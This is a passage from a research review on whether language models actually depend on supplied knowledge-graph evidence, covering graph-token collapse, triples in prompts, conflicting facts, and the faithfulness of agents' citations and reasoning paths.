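Recent systems usually feed the encoder's output into a language model that writes its answer, instead of scoring a fixed list of choices. *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* comes closest to repeating the early experiments on such a system. It examines G-Retriever, mainly with Llama 2 (7B). G-Retriever places a single graph token before the written-out triples. The tests use WebQSP and two other datasets, one about the contents of images and one about whether an argument supports or counters a claim.

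G-Retriever's graph tokens were nearly identical across questions. On WebQSP, their average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means the vectors point in exactly the same direction. Computing the token from another question's graph changed accuracy by about 1 point at most. A constant token with no graph input did at least as well as the real one on all three datasets, scoring 71.3% against 70.3% on WebQSP. Removing the written triples, by contrast, lowered accuracy by 19 to 51 points. The model got its facts from the text, and the graph token acted as a general-purpose prompt that depended little on the graph.

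Yet setting the same token to zero lowered scores by 60 to 82 points. A model can depend heavily on receiving a vector without depending on the graph information in it. This weakens the conclusion drawn from zeroing the vector in the 2020 experiment. On CommonsenseQA, the simple perturbations give independent evidence that the graph's content mattered. On OpenBookQA, they lowered MHGRN's score by at most one point, so there is much less reason to think it used the graph's content at all.

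The collapse also occurred in three later methods, including some that use many graph tokens instead of one. But a different training procedure, which first teaches the encoder to tell examples apart and then freezes it, produced distinct tokens. On the questions about images, swapping in another question's graph then lowered Llama 2's accuracy by 5.3 points, so the model was using the graph token's content. However, its overall accuracy with this training fell from 81.4% to 72.5%. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on WebQSP, the same procedure raised accuracy from 57.1% to 65.8%, but swapping graphs lowered it by only 2.1 points, so most of the improvement probably came from something other than the graph's content.

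Whether a model uses its encoded graph can depend on the dataset, even when the design and the task stay the same. In *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 (8B) to state how many hops, from one to five, separate two entities, a task that would seem to require the graph's structure. Across four graphs, their system's accuracy ranged from 36.5% to 76.6%, compared with 20% for guessing. They also tested it with the graph tokens shuffled and with none at all, and found three patterns. In one, shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy, so their content mattered. In another, shuffling did little harm. In the third, the system did about as well with no graph tokens, presumably because it had found other clues.

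*Concept-Grounded Attention* (Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades, 2026) tests attention weights as an explanation, which none of these other experiments does. The three work at SeKondBrain AI Labs, which developed the method they test, a way to build a graph into a language model's attention. On 200 multi-hop questions, the model gave 2.76 times as much attention to relevant concepts as to distracting ones, but the ratio was the same with the graph mechanism switched off, so the preference was already present in the pretrained model. The mechanism's own effect on attention was thousands of times too small to matter, and it changed none of the answers.

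Duggal and colleagues also tried a second mechanism, which lets the model attend directly to vectors for the concepts. This raised F1 from 0.188 to 0.221. When they supplied concepts from other questions instead, F1 was still 0.213, so about three-quarters of the gain came from the extra trainable parameters rather than the concepts. They conclude that attention measurements are uninformative without a comparison with the mechanism turned off. The same comparison would have improved the early papers that presented attention paths as explanations.

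### How much of a graph does pretraining absorb?

When designers put the graph into a model's weights through pretraining, there is no path to highlight, but researchers can still ask how many of the graph's facts the model learned. Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022) studied two such models, ERNIE and K-Adapter, in *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?* ERNIE combines the graph's entity vectors with its own during training. K-Adapter keeps the original model frozen and trains a few added layers to recognize which relation a sentence expresses.

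Their method compares each entity's vector before and after the graph training. They trained a small graph network to turn the old vectors into the new ones by mixing in vectors from neighbouring entities. If a neighbour contributes more than a tenth of the result, they count the triple linking it to the entity as absorbed. For example, (Adam Smith, place of birth, Kirkcaldy) just passed this threshold in K-Adapter, with a contribution of 0.108.

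By this measure, both models absorbed less than 30% of the triples. A breakdown for K-Adapter shows large differences between relations:

| Relation | Share of triples absorbed |
|---|---|
| Part of | 17.25% |
| Place of birth | 10.95% |
| Country | 0.12% |
| Date of birth | under 0.01% |
| All relations | 10.09% |

More training text didn't help. The number of sentences that expressed a triple had essentially no correlation with how well K-Adapter absorbed it (−0.0055).

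The method's obvious weakness is that it treats attention weights in the small network as an explanation, a step the other studies cast doubt on. Hou and colleagues also chose the threshold of a tenth by rule of thumb and ignored the names of relations. Some triples may have produced no detectable change because the original model already encoded them. That could partly explain the low figure for countries, though probably not for exact dates of birth.

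A retraining experiment makes the overall finding more credible. Hou and colleagues retrained K-Adapter using only the sentences that matched triples the model had absorbed, about 10% of the original text. The retrained model's F1 on an entity classification test was 75.95, compared with 75.94 for the full version, so the other 90% of the text had made no measurable difference to that task. ERNIE also did about as well after they dropped more than a third of its entity vectors.

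If a model absorbs few of the facts, its better scores may have little to do with them. *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023) tested this by replacing the triples that matched each text with random or irrelevant ones. Across 12 datasets, most of the methods it examined did about as well with the wrong triples, and sometimes better. Those methods include K-BERT, which inserts triples into the input text as words.

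## When triples are placed in the prompt, does the answer depend on them?

The answer usually depends on the triples. When researchers replace the relevant triples in a prompt with irrelevant ones, accuracy falls sharply, which didn't happen with most of the encoded graphs. But the model may be working the answer out from the triples, or it may be recalling the answer and giving it only because the triples seem to support it. Telling a model to use only the supplied facts makes its answers depend more on the triples, but doesn't show which of these it is doing.

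### Right, wrong and missing triples

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, varied the triples and the instructions separately. The experiment tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 125 questions about facts in Wikidata, without a search system. Each question came with a formal query that returns its answer. Canedo used this query to find the answer path, meaning the triples needed to reach the answer, and filled the rest of a 50-triple subgraph with real facts about nearby entities.

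Canedo tested the models with two prompts. In the strict prompt, Canedo told them to answer "using only the provided facts" and to list the triples they used. In the permissive prompt, Canedo told them to use the supplied information "along with your own knowledge". With each prompt, Canedo supplied either the question's own subgraph or one from a different question. With the strict prompt, Canedo also tried replacing the triples with "No facts are available". The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

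| Triples in the prompt | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The question's own subgraph | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's subgraph | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | Not tested |

Under the strict prompt, the models gave almost no correct answers without the right triples. The strict instruction made them withhold answers they could have given, since they scored 0.299 when Canedo gave them no triples and asked them to answer to the best of their knowledge. Canedo also attributes the score of 0.005 to models declining to answer. A reworded strict prompt had a similar effect, with a score of 0.019 without triples.

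Under the permissive prompt, which allowed the models to use their own knowledge, they kept some of their accuracy when given another question's triples. Nearly all of it came from questions they could already answer without a graph, on which they scored 0.551, compared with 0.006 on the rest. So the models needed the right triples when they didn't know the answer, but could often do without them when they did.

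The average of 0.627 therefore mixes questions the models could have answered from memory, like the one about Curie, with questions they could answer only from the triples.

The models also reacted differently to irrelevant triples. GPT-5 scored 0.387 with another question's subgraph and 0.334 with no triples, so it seems to have ignored the irrelevant facts and answered from memory. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored only 0.027 with another question's subgraph. The prompt without triples was worded differently, which makes these comparisons less reliable, but the wording was the same for every model, so it can't easily explain why irrelevant triples raised GPT-5's score and lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's.

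### Unrelated triples beside the right ones

Canedo tested which triples the answers depended on by keeping the answer path in every prompt and replacing some or all of the surrounding triples with triples from another question. Each prompt still contained 50 triples. The test used the strict prompt and four of the six models.

| Surrounding triples replaced | F1 | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.579 | 0.914 |
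| 25% | 0.584 | 0.902 |
| 50% | 0.583 | 0.893 |
| All | 0.583 | 0.888 |

Accuracy stayed flat, and it also barely changed on the 48 questions that the models couldn't answer without a graph, so the models weren't just ignoring the prompt and answering from memory. Together with the wrong-subgraph result, this suggests that the answers depend on the answer path and hardly at all on the facts around it. In a retrieval system, missing a needed triple is therefore much worse than fetching some irrelevant ones.

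However, the test was fairly easy. The answer path took up 23 of the 50 triples on average, so about half the prompt was still relevant after Canedo replaced everything else. The unrelated triples in each prompt also came from a single other question, which may make them easier to ignore than the scattered irrelevant triples that a real search system returns by mistake. Since Canedo never altered the path itself, the test doesn't show that the models followed it from one triple to the next.

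The citation score fell slightly. Canedo calls this score "evidence faithfulness", but it measures only whether the cited triples match triples in the supplied subgraph. A model that reached its answer without using the triples would still get full credit for citing real ones afterwards as justification, while a model that used the triples but misquoted them would lose credit.

Canedo's scorer made this mistake with one of the seven formats used for the triples. When the triples were in Cypher, a database language, models cited them in Cypher's notation and the scorer did not recognize them. Fixing the scorer raised that format's score from 0.686 to 0.839, with no change in the models' responses.

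Canedo says the score fell from 0.914 to 0.888 because models cited irrelevant triples more often. That doesn't quite fit the definition, because an irrelevant triple that was in the prompt should count as valid. Unless the scorer compared citations with the original subgraph, the models must have misquoted or invented triples slightly more often.

Citation quality and answer accuracy didn't improve together. When Canedo had the models list their triples before answering, the citation score rose by 0.028 and F1 fell by 0.021. Of the seven formats for writing triples, Turtle produced the most accurate answers and the least valid citations.

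### How a change of prompt can look like an effect of the graph

In an earlier version of the analysis, Canedo concluded that triples make answers worse on harder questions, lowering F1 by 0.082 at three hops and 0.338 at four. Canedo has retracted this finding. Only the prompts with triples included the strict instruction and its required answer format, so the comparison was between models that had to rely on the graph and models that were free to use their memory.

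When the prompts with and without triples both told the model to use only the supplied facts, adding triples raised F1 by 0.809 at one hop, 0.521 at two and 0.268 at three. The gain at four hops was 0.147, but there were only 12 such questions and the result isn't statistically significant. The original mistake, leaving that instruction out of the prompt without triples, is easy to make because the instruction seems pointless when no facts are supplied. Canedo suspects other studies have made the same mistake, but hasn't checked.

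The measured benefit of a graph depends on the prompt, even when models get the same prompt with and without the graph. Under the strict prompt, which forbade models to use their own knowledge, the right subgraph raised the average score from 0.035 to 0.579. But a user without a graph wouldn't normally impose that restriction, and models that were free to use their own knowledge scored 0.299. Compared with that score, the gain is about half as large. This also helps to explain why Canedo found a large benefit on public facts while Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, whose models could answer from memory when they had no graph, found none on medical questions.

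Canedo points out two comparisons that the results can't support:

- **Irrelevant triples against no triples.** Canedo never ran the permissive prompt without triples. The nearest substitute is the score of 0.299, which came from a differently worded prompt. The gap between that and 0.231 may therefore reflect the wording instead of any tendency of irrelevant triples to suppress recall.
- **The strict prompt against the permissive prompt, with the right triples.** The strict prompt required a fixed answer format, which the scoring program could read more reliably than free text. With a backup method for reading free text switched on, the permissive prompt scored 0.045 higher. With it switched off, the strict prompt scored 0.039 higher. Both differences are statistically significant, so the scores of 0.579 and 0.627 don't show which instruction is better.

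The results by number of hops have a further problem, because all the one-hop and two-hop questions came from one question set, LC-QuAD 2.0, and all the longer ones came from another, QALD-10. The sets also differ in how often the subgraph contained every reference answer, which it did for 76 of the 82 LC-QuAD questions but only 16 of the 43 from QALD. For a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the subgraph contained facts about Alexander von Humboldt and Alex Salmond. A model that obeyed the strict prompt should have declined to answer, so its low score would not measure its ability to follow a long path. *MissDiag* (2026) notes more generally that a lower score on an incomplete graph can combine the effects of missing evidence, the system's response to it and the way the test was run.

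### When the supplied facts contradict the model's memory

Unlike a subgraph from another question, which is only irrelevant, the false Vienna triples contradict what the model learned in training. Earlier studies disagree about which source models follow in such a conflict. According to the survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), some found that models stick to what they learned in training, and others that they follow the supplied documents. One study found that models accepted a false claim when it was coherent and the only evidence in the prompt, but gave the answer they had learned in training when the prompt contained evidence for both answers.

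*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026) tested whether models convey false triples less accurately than true ones. The researchers made false versions of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects by swapping in other entities of the same type. Nine open models turned the true and false triples into sentences, and another model, Kimi K3, rated from 1 to 5 how accurately each sentence conveyed its triples. Sentences from false triples scored only 0.049 lower on average than sentences from true ones. Kimi K3 also gave sentences about true facts higher scores than human raters did, which could explain the whole difference.

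Models didn't always follow false triples. When one triple dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year. The same model rejected a false release date of 1848 for an album because the singer hadn't been born yet. Telling models to treat the triples as authoritative barely changed the average score and left nearly half the outputs unchanged.

Many of the false triples may not have contradicted anything the models had learned, since even the best model sorted only 54% of the triples correctly into true, false and fictional. To check for this, Kochelka and colleagues grouped the triples by what each model treated as true. Among the largest models, the scores still differed by only 0.02. However, the task was to restate the triples, which is easier than using them to answer a question.

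In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found that the effect of contradicting a model's beliefs depends heavily on the task. They used passages of text instead of triples, and first established what each model believed. Contradictions did little harm when models only had to copy a sentence. When models had to answer multiple-choice questions using only the passage, all six did worse if it contradicted their beliefs. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower with implausible passages that contradicted its beliefs than with passages that agreed with them.

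They also tried the opposite instruction, telling the models to ignore the passage and answer from memory. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its beliefs, 33.7% when the passage made a plausible contrary claim, and 71.8% when the contrary claim was implausible. An instruction can therefore shift a model towards one source without eliminating the other's influence. These accuracy scores don't give the exact rate at which the model followed each source, because a wrong choice among the four options wasn't always the answer that the other source supported.

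One of the implausible passages attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party. Disregarding such claims is often sensible, even if it breaks the instruction. Automatic edits can also create implausible claims by accident. In the dataset Ju and colleagues built, swapping one city for another put the birthplace of the actor David Soul in "Amritsar, Illinois".

In a third experiment, from *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026), three commercial models read short texts about a person who shared a celebrity's name but differed in attributes such as job and country. The models had to label these attributes using only the text, and they never chose the celebrity's real attributes when these differed from the text. This was an easy case, however, because two people can share a name, so the text didn't contradict anything the models had learned about the celebrity.

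Memory had more influence when the text omitted the attributes. The correct label was then "cannot determine", but GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often when the text named the celebrity than when it used an invented name. For country, the difference was 6.8 points. Almost all of these labels were true of the celebrity, so a check against outside facts would have missed the problem.

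Offering the models a bonus in the prompt for specific labels weakened the instruction further, raising the rate of such answers by 12.4 points. Replacing the names with a placeholder eliminated those answers. So although the models in Canedo's experiment mostly declined when the graph lacked the answer, a developer can't assume that a strict instruction will make every model do so.

According to Canedo, planting false triples in a full graph system, RoG, cut its F1 from 70% to 38% in *RAG Safety* (2025), an earlier study of attacks on retrieval. This shows that the graph influenced many answers, but the attackers chose the triples to mislead, so the size of the drop isn't typical.

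### What a strict instruction leaves hidden

Even a model that obeys the strict instruction perfectly could be combining the facts in several ways. Suppose it receives the two Curie triples and must use nothing else. It could arrive at "Poland" by any of these routes:

- It follows the path from Curie to Warsaw to Poland.
- It sees that the question asks for a country and picks the only country in the prompt.
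- It recalls "Poland", sees that the triples support it, and concludes that it is allowed to give that answer.

In all three cases, the model would answer correctly with the right triples and decline with irrelevant ones, so Canedo's strict scores are consistent with any of them. The triples are necessary for the answer in every case, but in the last they only determine whether the model states something it already knew. The Vienna triples would expose a model doing this, but not one that picks the only country listed.

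Some of Canedo's other results make the second route less likely as a general explanation. The prompts with unrelated triples contained many other entities, so picking any entity of the right type would often have failed. The models also seem to have used the relations. Five of the seven formats named each relation, and the other two gave only its Wikidata code, such as P166 for "award received". On one-hop questions, F1 varied by up to 0.234 across all seven formats but by only 0.021 among the five that named the relations. The two formats without names also had a different syntax, which may account for some of the gap.

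Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, removed the triple that directly answered each question but left others from which a system could infer the answer. For example, a system might have to work out that Jaxon Bieber is Justin Bieber's brother from triples that give them the same father. Most systems struggled, though those with specially trained components, such as RoG, did better. Scores rose substantially when entities had readable names instead of numbers, which the researchers took as a sign that the models were relying on memory.

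That reading is plausible, but names might also help a model interpret the triples. And the missing facts don't always follow from the remaining ones. In one example, a system must infer that a child's father and uncle are brothers, but the uncle could be the mother's brother, so a careful model might not draw that conclusion.

An experiment with ordinary text supports the idea that familiar names help with more than recall. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. The questions still required the same reasoning. All nine models did worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed, with drops of up to 15.7 percentage points for some types of question. But when they answered questions about the invented versions incorrectly, they rarely gave the real-world answer.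 The models seem to have used the text, but less well when the names were unfamiliar. So even an answer drawn entirely from supplied facts may depend on what the model learned in training.

A model may also have to combine a triple from the prompt with a fact from memory. If the subgraph contained only the false triple (Warsaw, located in, Lithuania), the model would have to recall that Curie was born in Warsaw and then use the triple to answer "Lithuania". *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) classifies such mixed answers separately from those based on the graph alone.

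*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested this skill with yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One prompt stated that excessive rain makes deserts expand and asked whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were right 90% to 100% of the time when the stated fact agreed with their stored knowledge. When it contradicted that knowledge, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, and their answers sometimes followed the prompt and sometimes the stored knowledge. Some of the questions are debatable, since a person could accept that rain expands deserts and still doubt that it helps cacti.

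Under a strict prompt, the model should decline to answer in the Lithuania example, because the subgraph doesn't give Curie's birthplace. If it answered "Lithuania" anyway and cited the Warsaw triple, the citation would be valid but would not show that the first hop had come from memory.

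## When an agent walks the graph, does its path account for the answer?

An agent's path only partly accounts for its answer. When researchers deleted the few entities an agent had cited, most of its correct answers became wrong, so the citations pointed to information it needed. But agents sometimes reach right answers by wrong paths, or write a correct answer that their path doesn't lead to. Agents are harder to test than models with a fixed set of triples in the prompt. An agent chooses what to look up, so changing the graph can affect the search as well as the answer.

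### Visited, cited and written

An agent leaves a log of the entities it visited, a list of the entities it cited, and a final answer. Suppose an agent answering the Curie question looks up Marie Curie, her husband Pierre, the University of Paris, Warsaw and Poland, then cites Warsaw and Poland and answers "Poland".

The log is the most complete of these records, and it reliably shows what the agent fetched because an ordinary program keeps it. But it doesn't show which entries affected the answer. A tool that lists Curie's neighbours will return Pierre whether or not the model uses that entry. The citations narrow the list, but the model writes them, so it can omit something it used or cite something it didn't. The text may come partly or wholly from the model's memory, which is why *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*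 scores how much answers depend on the graph.

A path can even mislead readers about the order of events. In *Paths-over-Graph*, if the first search doesn't produce an answer, the model predicts further entities, and a program looks for paths that connect them to those in the question. If one of the predictions is the answer, the model guessed it before the program found the path, but a reader who sees only the path would assume the path came first.

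A path can also look more like a continuous chain of reasoning than it was. Many agents put the whole path so far into the prompt each time the model picks a relation. Shan and Luo (2026), in *Bounded Path Context*, tested whether this is necessary. Their program stored every path in full but hid the earlier hops from the model, Qwen3.5-9B, which saw only the question, the current entity and the relations available there. With the history hidden, F1 was 0.485 on WebQSP and 0.287 on CWQ, compared with 0.472 and 0.274 when all of it was visible. These differences are too small to show that hiding the history helps, but it clearly did little harm. Picking relations at random lowered F1 to 0.186 and 0.147, so the model's choices did matter. A smaller, 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with no history and best when it could see one previous hop.

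So a model that has reached Warsaw can pick "located in" without any information about how it got there. The path from Curie to Warsaw to Poland accurately records the search, but the model may not have considered it as a chain while searching. In Shan and Luo's system, the model doesn't receive complete paths until it writes the answer, when it gets up to eight.

### Removing what the agent cited

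In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) ran the most direct test of an agent's citations. They gave Mistral-Small-4, a 119-billion-parameter model, tools to search a graph, list an entity's neighbours and read the text attached to an entity. The graph had 1,815 entities and came from the material for 30 multi-hop questions, including distractor paragraphs. They excluded five questions that the model had answered correctly without the graph, leaving 25.

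The agent was right 19 times on those questions. It visited about 12 entities per question and cited about two. Terrenzi and colleagues also tested two variants with stricter citation rules. The "visited-only" agent can't cite an entity it hasn't visited, and the "evidence-first" agent must submit its evidence for validation before answering.

For each question, they sorted the entities by whether the agent had cited them, visited them without citing them, or never visited them. They then altered the graph and started a new agent on the same question.

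| Change to the graph | Main agent | Evidence-first | Visited-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 80% | 72% |
| Cited entities removed | 36% | 32% | 40% |
| As many random items removed | 84% | 76% | 80% |
| Only cited entities kept | 68% | 28% | 24% |
| All entities kept, but text readable only for cited ones | 72% | 60% | 64% |
| Visited but uncited entities removed | 68% | 68% | 60% |
| Visited but uncited entities kept but unreadable | 72% | 60% | 52% |

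Removing the cited entities halved the main agent's accuracy, while removing random ones did no harm. The agent needed the cited entities for most of its correct answers. But the model had failed these questions without a graph, so removing the information it needed would probably make it fail again, regardless of how it used that information. The agent still answered nine questions correctly without the cited entities, perhaps because the same facts were available elsewhere.

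The main agent's citations were nearly sufficient to answer the questions. Given only the entities it had cited, it got 17 right instead of 19. Under the same restriction, the evidence-first agent fell from 20 to 7 and the visited-only agent from 18 to 6. These larger drops are surprising because those two agents followed stricter rules, which were meant to keep them from adding citations afterwards or citing things they had never looked at.

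Terrenzi and colleagues attribute this result to agents also relying on uncited entities and the connections between them. A two-hop path has three entities, and these agents cited fewer than two on average. If an agent cites only Warsaw and Poland and researchers delete everything else, Curie and the triple about her birth disappear. Text attached to Warsaw might still mention her birth, but the agent has lost its starting point. When the researchers restored all the entities and blocked only the uncited text, the stricter agents recovered to 60% and 64%, which supports this explanation. However, the agents could still read short descriptions of the uncited entities, so some of the recovery may have come from facts in those descriptions.

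This doesn't explain why the main agent did so much better, since it cited barely more entities than the others. The citation rules may have caused some of the failures, because an agent that has to pass a check before it answers may get stuck in a graph with only two entities. Terrenzi and colleagues don't say how many of the failures were wrong answers and how many times the agent submitted no answer.

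Each agent answered only two or three fewer questions correctly when the entities it had visited but not cited were removed. The two stricter agents lost more correct answers when these entities were made unreadable than when they were removed. Terrenzi and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the entities' descriptions, but removing an entity deletes its description too. Perhaps the agents wasted steps on entities they could find but not read. The difference may also be chance, since it is only two questions for each agent.

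### How much can 25 questions show?

With 25 questions, each one is worth 4 percentage points. A new agent may also search differently even on an unaltered graph. Khan and Bhuyan argue that any experiment that edits an input and counts changed outputs should also report what happens without the edit. Terrenzi and colleagues don't report a second run on the unaltered graph, so we don't know how many answers would have changed anyway.

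The nearest substitute is random removal, which changed 31% of the main agent's answers, compared with 76% when the cited entities were removed. The 45-point gap is too large to be ordinary variation between runs. Keeping only the cited entities changed 40% of answers, much closer to the random figure. The paper describes the random condition in one place as removing entities and in another as removing pieces of text, so it may not be an exact match for removing the cited entities.

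The totals also combine gains and losses. With the cited entities removed, the main agent lost 13 of its 19 correct answers but gained three on questions it had previously got wrong. With only the cited entities, it lost five and gained three, a split that chance could easily produce. So for this agent there is good evidence that the citations were necessary, but no clear evidence that they were insufficient. That evidence comes from the stricter variants, where the losses were much larger. All these results come from one model and a small graph built around the test questions, so the percentages may not apply to other agents.

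### Checking written reasoning against a graph

Another test compares the agent's path with a reference path, the chain of triples that the question was written to require. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran an early version, without an agent and without giving the model a graph, in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*. They asked models to write their reasoning in steps before answering, matched each step to the most similar triple in Freebase, and then checked whether the triples formed a connected path from the question to a correct answer.

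In tests by Nguyen and colleagues on multi-hop questions from CWQ, ChatGPT's F1 was 49.9 for answers but 37.1 for reasoning. Vicuna, an open model with 33 billion parameters, scored 44.5 and 15.9. Across all the models, the average gap between answer and reasoning scores was about 16 points on CWQ and on a second set, GrailQA. The researchers conclude that models often reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning. The models were much better at judging paths than at writing them. When shown a question, its answer and a path, they could usually tell whether the path was valid. Their accuracy on CWQ was between 75% and 93% in the simplest version of this test.

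Some of the gap comes from errors in the checking program. Two people reviewed 100 of ChatGPT's CWQ responses and found that the program had rejected about 16% of the reasoning they considered valid. If the program made errors at the same rate throughout, ChatGPT's true reasoning score was about 42, and the gap shrinks from 13 points to 8. On GrailQA, no model scored above 5 for reasoning, but the human review didn't cover that dataset, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from the models and how much from the program.

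Nguyen and colleagues call reasoning "faithful" if a valid path for it exists in the graph, so reasoning would still count as faithful if the model recalled the answer and then wrote a correct justification.

The gap hasn't disappeared with newer models. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026), which also tested models without a graph, examined the written reasoning behind answers that a model had chosen by majority vote over several attempts. For a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, at most 44% of the reasoning behind the winning answers was sound on any of the tests. Phi-4 reached 84% on medical questions and 86% on general ones, but only 42% on a hard science test.

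### Path edit distance

An agent's path is easier to check than free text, because it already consists of triples. Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Path Matters*, measured how far an agent's path is from the reference with path edit distance, or PED:

PED = the fewest triples to insert, delete or replace to turn the agent's path into the reference path

A PED of 0 is an exact match. For the Curie question, the reference path has two triples, from Curie to Warsaw and from Warsaw to Poland. If an agent instead took the single triple (Marie Curie, country of birth, Poland), its answer would still be correct, but its PED would be 2, because matching the reference path would require replacing that triple and inserting another.

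Hernandez and colleagues used a deliberately simple set-up to test eight small models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters. At each step, a program lists the triples that lead away from the current entity, and the model picks one and decides whether to stop. The program returns the entity where the model stops as the answer, so the model never writes the answer itself. The path is therefore the direct cause of the answer, but it doesn't show why the model picked each triple.

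One of their graphs, KINSHIP, describes 24 people in two families. Ministral 3 got the most answers right, but Gemma 4 stayed closest to the reference paths.

| Model on KINSHIP | Correct answers | PED |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 94.1% | 0.208 |
| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 91.1% | 0.158 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 82.2% | 0.446 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 43.6% | 0.832 |

The difference between the top two models, Ministral and Gemma, is small. Ministral answered three more of the 101 questions correctly, but its paths needed 21 corrections in total, against Gemma's 16. On a much larger graph, drawn from Wikidata, Ministral was best by both measures. Rankings by answer accuracy and path accuracy can therefore differ, but most models with accurate answers also had accurate paths.

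The split is much wider in *Theseus in the Graph* (Hernandez, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper that introduced the measure. It tested older graph-walking systems, which are small trained networks that use a language model only to encode the question. On KINSHIP, MINERVA answered 94.1% of questions correctly with an average PED of 2.17, on questions whose reference paths have two or three triples. For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that is given the answer and takes the shortest route to it without using the question. That program scored 2.10, so MINERVA's paths were on average no closer to the reference. Another system, SQUIRE, had better paths, with a PED of 1.69, but only 40.9% of its answers were right.

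In a small family, many routes lead to the same person. If the question is "Who is the mother of Anna's brother?", an agent can go straight from Anna to her mother and answer correctly without finding the brother. Skipping him would give a wrong answer if the question were about his wife.

An example in the prompt can also improve a model's answers without improving its paths. In *The Path Matters*, one solved question in the prompt raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on single-answer Wikidata questions from 25.7% to 35.1%, but its PED got slightly worse, from 2.17 to 2.23. For Gemma 4 on KINSHIP, the example improved both, raising accuracy from 65.3% to 91.1% and lowering PED from 0.634 to 0.158.

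### Right text, wrong path

Most agents write their own answers, so the text can be correct even when the path is wrong. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by running their three strongest models in a ToG-style search, in which the model writes the answer. They scored the written answer separately from the endpoint, the entity where the top-ranked path finished. Width is the number of paths the search keeps.

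| Model | Simple walk: endpoint correct | Width 1: endpoint correct | Width 1: text correct | Width 3: endpoint correct | Width 3: text correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 72.8% | 28.9% | 41.2% | 15.2% | 30.7% |
| Ministral 3 | 89.4% | 30.3% | 48.3% | 25.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3 | 82.4% | 54.7% | 70.0% | 39.3% | 69.3% |

In every case, the written answers were more accurate than the path endpoints. At width 3, Qwen3 wrote the correct answer to 69.3% of questions, but its top path ended at a correct answer for only 39.3%. So for at least 30% of the questions, the text was right but the top path ended at a wrong answer, which checking only the written answers would not reveal.

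This could happen in several ways. One of the two lower-ranked paths might have ended at the right entity. The top path might have passed through the answer and gone one hop too far, and would still contain the supporting triples. Or the model might have answered from memory. Lower-ranked paths can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 still had a gap of 15 points at width 1, where there is only one path. Hernandez and colleagues don't report how the models did on these questions without a graph, which would help show how much came from memory.

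Some of the correct answers that Sun and colleagues got with the original ToG came from the model's memory alone, but they used larger models and different questions. The new results don't show that searching makes small models worse in general. The ToG-style prompts lacked the solved example that the simple walk had, and the search added several decisions at once, such as which entities to drop and when the evidence was sufficient.

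Some agents also write down their thoughts between searches, which ought to show how they got from evidence to answer. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with agents that search text instead of a graph, using another model to judge whether each thought properly used what the agent had just retrieved. On HotpotQA, Search-R1, an agent trained with rewards for correct answers, scored 0.564 out of 1, and the best agent they tested scored 0.586.

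Two versions of Search-R1 were about equally accurate on Natural Questions, but the written thoughts of one gave almost no account of its answers. That version answered 48.8% of questions correctly but scored only 0.241 for using what it retrieved, and its answer appeared in its last thought just 3% of the time. The other answered 48.0% correctly and scored 0.685. Adding rewards for consistent thoughts raised the scores, but the judge saw only the text, so it couldn't determine whether the thoughts had led to the answers.

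### A matching path can still mislead

*Theseus in the Graph* notes in its limitations section that a reference path is just one valid route, and warns against treating such paths as unique explanations. An agent that uses Curie's country of birth has a PED of 2, but it has made no mistake if the graph is correct.

A PED of 0 also doesn't prove that the model worked the answer out from the path. In the simple walk, the program shows the model where each triple leads, so a model that has reached Warsaw and already remembers that the answer is Poland can pick the triple that ends in Poland. Its path would match the reference, and the program would take the answer from that path, but the model would have chosen the last step from memory. This is less likely on KINSHIP, which covers two obscure family trees, than on a graph of public facts from Wikidata.

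Developers have also started to use reference paths in training. *PathRouter* (2026) trains agents partly on how much of the reference path they retrieve, to distinguish agents that look for evidence from those that take a shortcut to the answer. This should give readers better evidence to check. But an agent trained to retrieve the reference path may do so even when it could answer without it, so retrieving that path would be weaker evidence that the answer depended on it.

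## What if the answer must be computed from the graph itself?

If a database computes the answer by running a query, the query shows exactly how the answer follows from the graph, but not why the language model wrote that query. Many other designs that promise faithful reasoning offer less. They restrict what the model can write on its way to an answer, so that every triple it writes exists in the graph, but the model still produces the answer itself. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey, distinguishes restricting the model's options from running a query, which returns a result the model didn't generate.

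### A query that a reader can check and rerun

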